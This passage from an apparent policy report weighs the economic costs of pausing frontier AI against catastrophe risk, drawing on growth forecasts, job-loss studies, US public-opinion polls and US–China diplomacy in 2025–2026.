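Half of the gap comes from the third row, which is mostly a disagreement about timing. Acemoglu counts what firms will automate within ten years, while Goldman Sachs counts what they will automate once adoption is complete. Nathan's publication compares the two forecasts for 2034 and puts the effect on US GDP at 6.1% for Goldman Sachs and 0.9% for Acemoglu. That is still a sevenfold difference, down from seventeenfold in the table.

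### Forecasts from 2026

Most estimates from international bodies fall between those two. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) starts from a forecast that, without AI, world productivity will grow by only 0.8% a year in the 2020s and 2030s, down from 1.4% in the 2000s. It then considers three scenarios with AI. In the first, AI adds 0.6 points a year to productivity growth, the midpoint of published estimates, and in the second it adds 1 point. In the third, productivity grows by 2.7% a year, matching the strongest decade on record. The first scenario would not return world economic growth to its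 average in the 2000s, but the third would make the 2030s the strongest decade since the 1970s. The gain in the second scenario is close to that from electricity in Europe, which added about 0.9 points a year once factories had adopted it. Information technology added about 0.5 points a year in the United States.

None of these estimates allows for AI that does research by itself. In growth theory, lasting growth comes from new ideas, whose supply depends on the number of researchers. Each advance also tends to be harder than the last, so growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents replace them and can copy themselves. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from chosen ranges.

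In the simulations, the economy grew by 1.8% a year without AI and by 2.0% with assistive AI, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast. With autonomous agents, it grew by 5.8% a year on average and by 4.6% in the median simulation. By 2045, the average economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large as with assistive AI. The gains arrived suddenly. Agents hardly affected growth when they made up less than a quarter of researchers, but at 90% or more they raised annual growth by at least 25 percentage points by 2045.

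These numbers depend on inputs that nobody can yet measure. The most influential is how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run, and its range spans a factor of 1,000. The model also assumes that AI agents are safe, that they can replace any worker, and that electricity never limits their number. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound. A government could reasonably use it to show how large the income gains might be, but not how likely any gain is.

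### Which countries gain

Most forecasts predict that rich countries will gain more from AI, because more of their work is office work. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that by 2034 AI will add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in the United States, 0.3 on average in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. If those differences lasted ten years, AI would raise US output by about 2% relative to that of the advanced emerging economies. That is a small shift, and hard to reconcile with calling AI development a race. But in Sytsma's model, adopting AI agents makes annual growth 3.8 percentage points higher than doing without them, a gap that would change the balance of power within a generation.

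Poorer countries are less equipped to benefit from AI. The World Bank reports that emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and the poorest countries had less than 0.1%. Only one person in four in the poorest countries used the internet in 2022. AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but 26% in low-income ones. Still, customer-support workers in the Philippines became 15% more productive with an AI assistant. The Bank's three scenarios assume the same productivity gain everywhere, which it calls especially optimistic for poorer countries.

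Some countries already earn money from AI by supplying the equipment. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that demand for AI was helping countries in the technology supply chain, while war was hurting energy importers. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that by October the United States and China made up more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, and that 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The war caused part of that drop, so it does not measure AI's contribution.

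A limit on frontier AI would therefore cost countries very different amounts. The United States and China would give up the most expected income. Countries that export chips and equipment, even those that develop no frontier AI, could lose orders as soon as companies cancelled data centres. Most poor countries would lose little, because a lack of electricity, internet access and skills limits their gains from AI more than the quality of the best model does.

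### Inventing first or adopting widely

The argument for developing advanced AI first is strongest if Sytsma's sudden acceleration is real. A country whose AI took over most research would quickly outgrow one that was a year behind, and might use the extra income to stay ahead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks American strategy puts too much weight on being first. As Jackson summarises his argument, the benefits arrive as AI spreads through the economy, which is a longer process than creating it, so a country can be first to create sufficiently advanced AI and still fall behind.

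The history of earlier technologies supports Ding's argument. American productivity growth accelerated about 20 years after the invention of the electric motor, and again about 20 years after that of the personal computer, when roughly half of businesses had adopted each technology (Hatzius and colleagues). Being first is also worth less if others can copy. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will offset some of the benefits, so a country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could gain more than earlier adopters.

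The historical cases involve machines that people had to install and learn to use. AI that could redesign a company's work itself could spread much faster, and the race to develop it first would then matter more than Ding claims. Until that happens, a pause in development would leave most of the economic competition open, because firms could keep adopting existing systems. That reduces the advantage of winning the race and makes a pause easier to accept. A pause would be harder to accept for a leading country that is better at inventing AI than at adopting it, because it would stop the part of the competition that country was winning.

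### What the 2026 data show

Goldman Sachs economists had found no meaningful economy-wide link between AI adoption and productivity as of March 2026, although companies reported a median gain of around 30% in two uses (Fortune (2026)). One of the bank's economists said the effect of computers took 15 years to show up clearly in the data (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*).

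The lack of a link does not refute either forecast, because Acemoglu's extra tenth of a percentage point a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and Goldman Sachs expected no measurable effect on US GDP before 2027.

A large gain on one task can also lead to a smaller gain across the whole economy. The World Bank cites gains of 50% or more on some tasks, but expert users sometimes benefit little or become less productive. The estimates also come from early adopters, so they may not hold for other firms. Work that AI cannot speed up limits total output too. Forecasts that apply a large task-level saving to the whole economy will therefore tend to be too high, at least until companies reorganise.

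### The price of a one-year pause

A one-year delay in AI's gains costs less than the headline forecasts suggest. Suppose AI will raise GDP by 0.9%, in ten equal annual steps. If every step comes a year late, then for ten years GDP is 0.09% lower than it would have been, and after that there is no difference. The total loss is 0.9% of one year's GDP. Economists also discount later losses, and at 8% a year, Sytsma's central rate, the cost falls to 0.6%.

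In the high estimate, Sytsma values starting self-copying AI a year earlier at 60% of one year's GDP in the median simulation, or about $1.4 trillion for each month earlier. This figure needs adjusting because the calculation moves the entire economy forward by a year, including growth that would happen without AI. That growth, at 1.8% a year, accounts for roughly 20 of the 60 percentage points.

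Table 7. Cost to the United States of delaying AI's gains by a year (8% discount rate, GDP of $28 trillion)

| Forecast | Share of one year's GDP | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.6% | $170 billion |
| Goldman Sachs (6.1% by 2034) | 4% | $1.1 trillion |
| Sytsma, median, without ordinary growth | 40% | $11 trillion |
| Sytsma, 95th percentile, without ordinary growth | 360% | $100 trillion |

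The table shows the cost of stopping both AI development and adoption for a year. Pausing only development would cost less, especially in the low rows, because existing systems would stay in use. Acemoglu's estimated gains come from automating familiar tasks, and fewer than one in five American firms use AI (World Bank), so the rest could spend the year adopting existing systems. The cost might then be close to zero. In Sytsma's model, the gains come from systems that do not exist yet, so a complete halt to development would cost nearly the full amount in the table. A cap on training compute would cost less because it would slow progress without stopping it.

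An AI pause could also reduce investment. The World Bank expects AI to raise growth in the near term mainly through spending on the technology, and companies might cancel data centres as soon as a government announced a pause.

If the United States paused alone, it could lose less income than under a mutual pause, because it could buy or copy what others developed in the meantime. But it would lose much more of its competitive position. With the seven-month lead that Finke assumes, a year's pause would leave the United States five months behind China if China kept up its pace, whereas a mutual pause would preserve the lead. A government that insists on reciprocity is therefore mainly protecting its competitive position, not its income.

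### Growth against catastrophe

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has studied how much danger a society should accept in return for growth, argues that growth stays moderate and manageable while AI progress still needs human labour, but that explosive growth and loss of control both become realistic if AI can multiply its own research effort (Sytsma). Because the two tend to come together, a government that believes a pause would give up the 40% in Table 7 should also assume a higher risk of losing control than one that believes the 0.6%.

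The best choice in this trade-off depends heavily on attitudes to risk, as a simplified example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year, each year brings a 1% chance of human extinction, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. If people value a year of life at six times their annual income, another year of AI brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so they should continue. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their annual income, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

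How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

Table 8. When to stop if AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction

| Risk aversion | Each doubling of income is worth | Stop after | Income by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | as much as the previous one | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
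| 2 | half as much as the previous one | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | a quarter as much as the previous one | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Two governments with the same forecasts could thus disagree completely about a pause. But neither should start if the yearly risk reaches the extra growth divided by six, which is 1.7% in this example. That threshold is 0.6% for the 3.8 points of extra growth in Sytsma's model and about 0.015% for Acemoglu's forecast.

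By the same valuation, if Americans have about 40 years of life left on average, extinction would cost them the equivalent of about 70 years of GDP at an 8% discount rate. A one-year pause would then break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points on Acemoglu's forecast, 0.06 on Goldman Sachs's, 0.6 on Sytsma's median and 5 in Sytsma's most extreme simulations. On safety spending, Jones similarly concludes that even at a 1% probability of catastrophe, "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful" (Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)).

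Forgone income is therefore a poor reason to refuse a mutual pause, unless a government thinks the risk of catastrophe is very small or that a year's pause would do little to reduce it. A government could reasonably doubt that a year would help much, because nobody has measured how much safer AI would be after the delay. It has more reason to doubt the benefit of pausing alone, since a rival could cause the same catastrophe in the meantime.

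Sytsma calculates that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, with lower figures for more risk-averse planners. If autonomous AI were given up permanently, economic growth after 2045 would raise the benefits required.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman considered the speed of adoption instead, and found that adopting a risky technology gradually can be best because society learns about the dangers along the way (Sytsma). As an invented example, suppose a technology would add 4 to national income each year, but there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost 100 if everyone used it. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected loss of 6 in the first year (4 − 10), while trying it in a tenth of the economy has an expected loss of 0.6. If the trial is enough to reveal any flaw, the country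 can adopt the technology fully in the 90% of cases where it is safe, and expect to gain 3.6 in the second year. Over the two years, starting with a trial has an expected gain of 3, compared with an expected loss of 2.4 from immediate adoption.

A country can run such a trial without a treaty when a flaw would do most of its damage within that country's borders, but not when the risk is loss of control, which could begin in another country's laboratory.

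## Jobs, labour shortages and the politics of AI restraint

When AI replaces workers, most of the harm falls within the country that adopted it, so a government can respond with its own laws instead of a treaty. But some work can move abroad, and some governments worry more about labour shortages than unemployment. Governments therefore have labour-market reasons both to resist limits on AI and to want them.

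### Replacing missing workers

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million in 2024, or just under 0.6% a year. If the workforce shrinks that fast, output per worker has to grow by about 0.6% a year to keep total output level. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.3 points a year in developed economies outside the United States, which would supply about half of that growth. So far Japan has coped because more women and older people have taken jobs, and total employment reached a record in 2024, but that source of workers will eventually run out.

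Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, directs the government to support AI research and use. It calls for companies to cooperate but sets no penalties. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted the first strategy under the act, which aims to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Abroad, Japan evidently accepts international rules that require little of its companies. It led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023, and has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention.

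A shortage of workers only partly explains Japan's AI law. The government also justified it on the grounds that Japan lags in AI investment and use, a reason that would also apply in a country with a young population. South Korea has an even lower birth rate, yet its AI law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government there is delaying the fines for at least a year.

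Labour shortages are also more a reason to use AI than to develop it. If AI development were paused, Japanese companies could continue to automate office work with existing systems. A pause would hurt Japan more if the jobs it most needs to fill, such as caring for the elderly, require much better AI than exists today.

### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

In 2024 the IMF estimated that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide. Its economists sorted these jobs by whether AI is more likely to help the worker or do the work instead, based on features such as how much responsibility a job carries.

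Table 9. Share of all jobs exposed to AI, by country income group (IMF, 2024)

| | AI more likely to help | AI more likely to replace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Advanced economies have the most jobs at risk, so demand for protection should be strongest there. But replacement makes up a larger share of exposure to AI in low-income countries (69%) than in advanced economies (55%). These figures describe what AI could do to existing jobs and are not a forecast of unemployment.

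The best-known evidence of actual job losses comes from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so companies cutting staff of every kind do not explain the result. In a revision with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimated that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

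The 19% gap measures employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would be down by 11%.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates of the payroll figures, cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that links AI exposure to higher employment in whole sectors. Their data end in 2024, and a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. A study by Tucker finds that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after the release of ChatGPT, but some of the decline may have started earlier. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. The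 gap has widened steadily since then, which is harder to explain by a single shock.

Workers who keep their jobs can also end up with a smaller share of national income, if their pay grows more slowly than the rest of it. The share of US income that goes to employees has been falling slowly since about 1970, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline. A government could use taxes and benefits to reverse it without China's agreement.

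### Work that crosses borders

Governments have more reason to want a treaty if work goes to whichever country automates first. Suppose a support call costs $4 with human staff and $1 with AI. If one country bans AI for this work, customers can move their contracts to a country that allows it. The first country's workers lose their jobs anyway, and its companies lose the revenue. The second country gains income but few jobs, since software answers the calls.

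A government that fears AI will replace workers would want a common limit on how companies use AI. Most proposals for a treaty on frontier AI limit training instead, so they would protect only the jobs that today's systems cannot do.

Call centres are a good place to look for AI's effect on jobs. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

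The Philippine industry's own figures look much better. Its association says contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026), in the Straits Times. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also describes rapid growth in overseas call centres.

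These accounts are compatible if companies are moving some of the remaining work to cheaper countries and automating the rest. But the Philippine figures suggest a slowdown. Nearly doubling in nine years means growth of close to 8% a year, while adding 60,000 workers to an industry of 2 million is growth of about 3%.

Cheaper service can also increase demand. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, and economists now apply his idea to call centres. If an AI assistant makes each worker 15% more productive, as the World Bank reports for Philippine customer support, a call centre needs 13% fewer workers to handle the same number of calls. Employment grows only if the number of calls rises by more than 15%. If AI could handle the calls alone, no increase in demand would save these jobs.

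India faces a similar choice with more jobs at stake. NITI Aayog, a government think tank, warned in 2025 that India's technology services industry could lose about 2 million jobs by 2031, or gain up to 4 million if the country prepared well. Both countries need AI assistants to stay competitive, but both could suffer from systems capable enough to replace their workers. A cap on frontier training that left current tools in use might therefore suit them, at least for jobs.

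### China's push for adoption

China's government is promoting AI while worrying about its effect on employment. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Under the same plan, officials are to assess the risks to employment and favour innovation that creates jobs. That month, unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students reached 18.9%, the highest since China adopted its current counting method in December 2023. Although graduates now face a shortage of jobs, China could later face a shortage of workers because its working-age population is shrinking.

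The authorities have tried to manage this through domestic law. In December 2025 Beijing officials publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map data collector after automating the job. Such rulings slow layoffs without slowing AI development.

Popular pressure works differently in China than in a democracy. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate there is quiet because the state controls it, not because people consent. If so, China's leaders could sign an agreement limiting AI without first winning public support, but discontented workers would also struggle to push them into one. Fear of unrest could still affect the leaders' decisions.

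### Leaders with two audiences

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a "two-level game" in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the groups at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called all the agreements that a country would ratify its "win-set". A deal between two countries is possible only if their win-sets overlap.

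Suppose the American and Chinese leaders both want to cap AI training and only need to agree on how many surprise inspections each side must accept per year. The US Senate would reject any treaty with fewer than ten, while the Chinese leader cannot get the security services to accept more than six. The talks fail, although both leaders want a deal. If public worry about AI persuaded senators to settle for five, the leaders could agree on five or six. Distrust of China could instead raise the Senate's minimum to twelve.

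Ratification rules can also block an agreement. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are there. President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate refused to approve it. Putnam called this "involuntary defection", because the leader intends to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified. Verification cannot prevent this kind of failure. A small win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject less favourable terms.

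Putnam expected the people most affected by a deal to have the most influence over it. AI developers and chip companies can estimate what a training cap would cost them, but an office worker can rarely tell whether it would save a particular job. Worry about employment may therefore have less influence in the Senate than one would expect from how widespread it is.

### From worry to treaties

Many Americans worry about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults hold that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. The poll covered 2,140 people in September 2026 and has a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to give high priority to protecting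 workers, and about as many say the same about keeping AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half say so about competing with China.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of likely voters aged 65 and over are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Yet workers in their early twenties seem to have lost the most work, according to the payroll study. Job losses so far are therefore unlikely to be the main source of public concern.

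Support for restraint may be weaker when a question mentions falling behind rivals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans surveyed in September 2026 backed independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slow development. In the same survey, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling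 behind. These polls differ in wording and sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

They also don't measure support for a treaty, because each concerns restraint by the United States alone, whereas a treaty would restrain China too. Someone who refuses to fall behind could consistently support a mutual limit if they believed China would keep it. Many Americans don't believe that. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found in 2024 or earlier that 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

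Public support for international cooperation on AI is mixed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 55% favoured coordinating standards with allies, while 71% favoured mandatory safety tests before release. Support among Republicans was 49%, which matters because a two-thirds vote in the Senate normally requires both parties. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

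People who want their country to lead in AI can also support shared institutions. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher. Asked whom they would trust to manage and operate advanced AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above", followed by multinational and public-private partnerships. For each extra point of importance they gave to American leadership, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 18% higher. However, the question did not mention China as a partner or any limit on development.

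The most direct comparison of countries is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies had control, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of making the rules international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Support for such rules was weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

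Worry about AI may not make people trust a rival. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people who saw AI as beneficial to society and favoured international cooperation had more trust in foreign actors, including rivals.

Voters can nevertheless support a treaty after hearing that it might help rivals. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented 1,202 Americans with arguments for and against banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the objection that a ban could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 74% supported a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. But most voters earn no income from autonomous weapons, so a limit on frontier AI would be a harder test of public support.

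No published survey experiment appears to test directly whether Americans would support a limit on frontier AI if China also complied. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment that varied messages about an arms race instead. Most messages had little effect, but a warning about the risks of such a race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. A proper test would describe the same limit to randomly assigned groups, telling one that only the United States would comply, another that China had promised to comply, and a third that inspectors had confirmed China's compliance.

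Experiments on climate policy are the closest evidence on whether public support for AI restraint would depend on other countries taking part, and their results conflict. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in four Western countries were more willing to support a climate agreement when more countries joined it. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in 2014 that few people wanted their own country to limit its fossil fuel use only if others did, although many favoured punishing countries that broke a treaty. People may care more about reciprocity in AI, because restraint by one country alone could give a rival a decisive military lead, which is not a risk with emissions cuts.

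## The United States, from the Paris summit to the Shenzhen meeting

Between February 2025 and November 2026, the United States government refused to sign a mild international statement on AI, rejected global AI governance at the UN, and agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these decisions concerned a limit on AI development, so they only hint at how the government would respond to a proposed limit. But officials often explained their decisions publicly, so their stated reasons can be compared with what they did.

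### The Paris statement

On 10 and 11 February 2025, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civilian uses of AI. Its signatories promised to widen access to AI, keep it "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and make it sustainable. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that 60 countries signed, including France, China and India. The statement set no limits on training and provided for no inspectors, so signing it would have placed almost no burden on American companies.

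The United States declined anyway and did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. It had questioned the wording, according to reports at the time, which reportedly mentioned "sustainable and inclusive AI" (The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025)). The best guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

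Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

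He also said that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. That is at least $350 billion, about twice what a one-year delay would cost the country on Acemoglu's forecast. The two amounts measure different things, because companies can spend money elsewhere if they don't invest it in AI. But politicians can point to a new data centre more easily than to the growth that a delay would prevent.

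Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance complained that the EU's rules on online content and data protection burden American companies, and said his government "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on them. He did call for international rules, but ones that foster AI instead of stifling it. He also attacked cheap technology from authoritarian countries, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (DW). A month earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model, and Nvidia's share price had dropped 17%.

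Rivalry with China cannot fully explain the refusal. In 2023 the United States, along with China, had endorsed the equally undemanding Bletchley Declaration. The Biden administration was restricting exports of advanced chips to China at the time, so it too wanted to stay ahead. DeepSeek had since made the American lead look smaller, but the more obvious change was the new president, who had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

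### Britain's objection

The United Kingdom also declined to sign, officially because the statement was too weak. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not objecting to environmental language as such.

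Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was not convinced. He told the BBC that it was difficult to see what in the statement the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington's lead.

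Britain's complaint about security is a little odd, because the earlier summits, the first of which Britain hosted, were also limited to civilian AI. But the Bletchley Declaration had discussed catastrophic misuse, and a government worried about that could fairly find the Paris text inadequate. A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the concern was real. Competitiveness probably also played some part. Downing Street spoke of balancing "opportunity and security", and Twycross promised that future British legislation would encourage innovation and keep the burden on business low.

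### Rejecting global governance

The American position hardened that autumn. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. On 24 September the Security Council debated AI, and Guterres asked for global regulatory frameworks and a binding ban on weapons that operate without human control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, replied that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Axios (2025)).

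Kratsios defended this on economic and political grounds, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said that broad regulation stifles innovation. He also claimed that regulation encourages centralisation and so increases the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he considered obstacles to progress.

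Kratsios left room for some cooperation, saying that a good future with AI depended partly on "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations. That description would fit a deal between two presidents but not a UN regulator.

Kratsios also described a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, so that allies could build their own AI industries on it. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects this to a July 2025 executive order on AI exports that aimed to spread American technology, standards and governance models worldwide. If other countries' rules followed American ones, American companies could sell the same product everywhere. The government therefore had a commercial reason to oppose rules written by others, even rules that would not slow AI down.

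At the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, a position he said the administration had stated "many times" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

Four months later, on 25 June 2026, the government offered an alternative. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, about a third as many as had signed in Paris.

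Some governments see sovereignty as control over every layer of AI technology within their own borders. Helberg instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs while specialising and trading with trusted partners. For most countries that would mean relying on American chips and models. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed the "myth" of global AI governance through the UN or the organisation that China was about to found in Shanghai.

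### Calls to slow down

By then, Trump and Xi Jinping had also discussed AI regulation at their May 2026 meeting and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This request stops short of a pause, because a government could help develop the tools without deciding to use them. The letter may have raised the profile of the September talks, but it cannot have caused them, since the two presidents had already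 agreed in May to talk.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

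A company that slows down alone may fall behind, like a state in the race models, so it has reason to want a rule that also binds its competitors. A domestic law could bind the American ones, but restraining the others would require an agreement with China or some way of holding China back.

The government was urging other countries not to set up AI regulators while it was still unsure how much oversight it wanted at home. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported in early September that the White House had completed a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it. Officials were still debating whether to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and the Commerce Department was competing with Kratsios's office for control of AI policy.

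Trump himself showed little doubt. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month.

### The Washington summit

Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Some American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a breakthrough on AI. Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always remain under human control. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

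Late on the second day, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would open a channel for incidents involving AI and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new official name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

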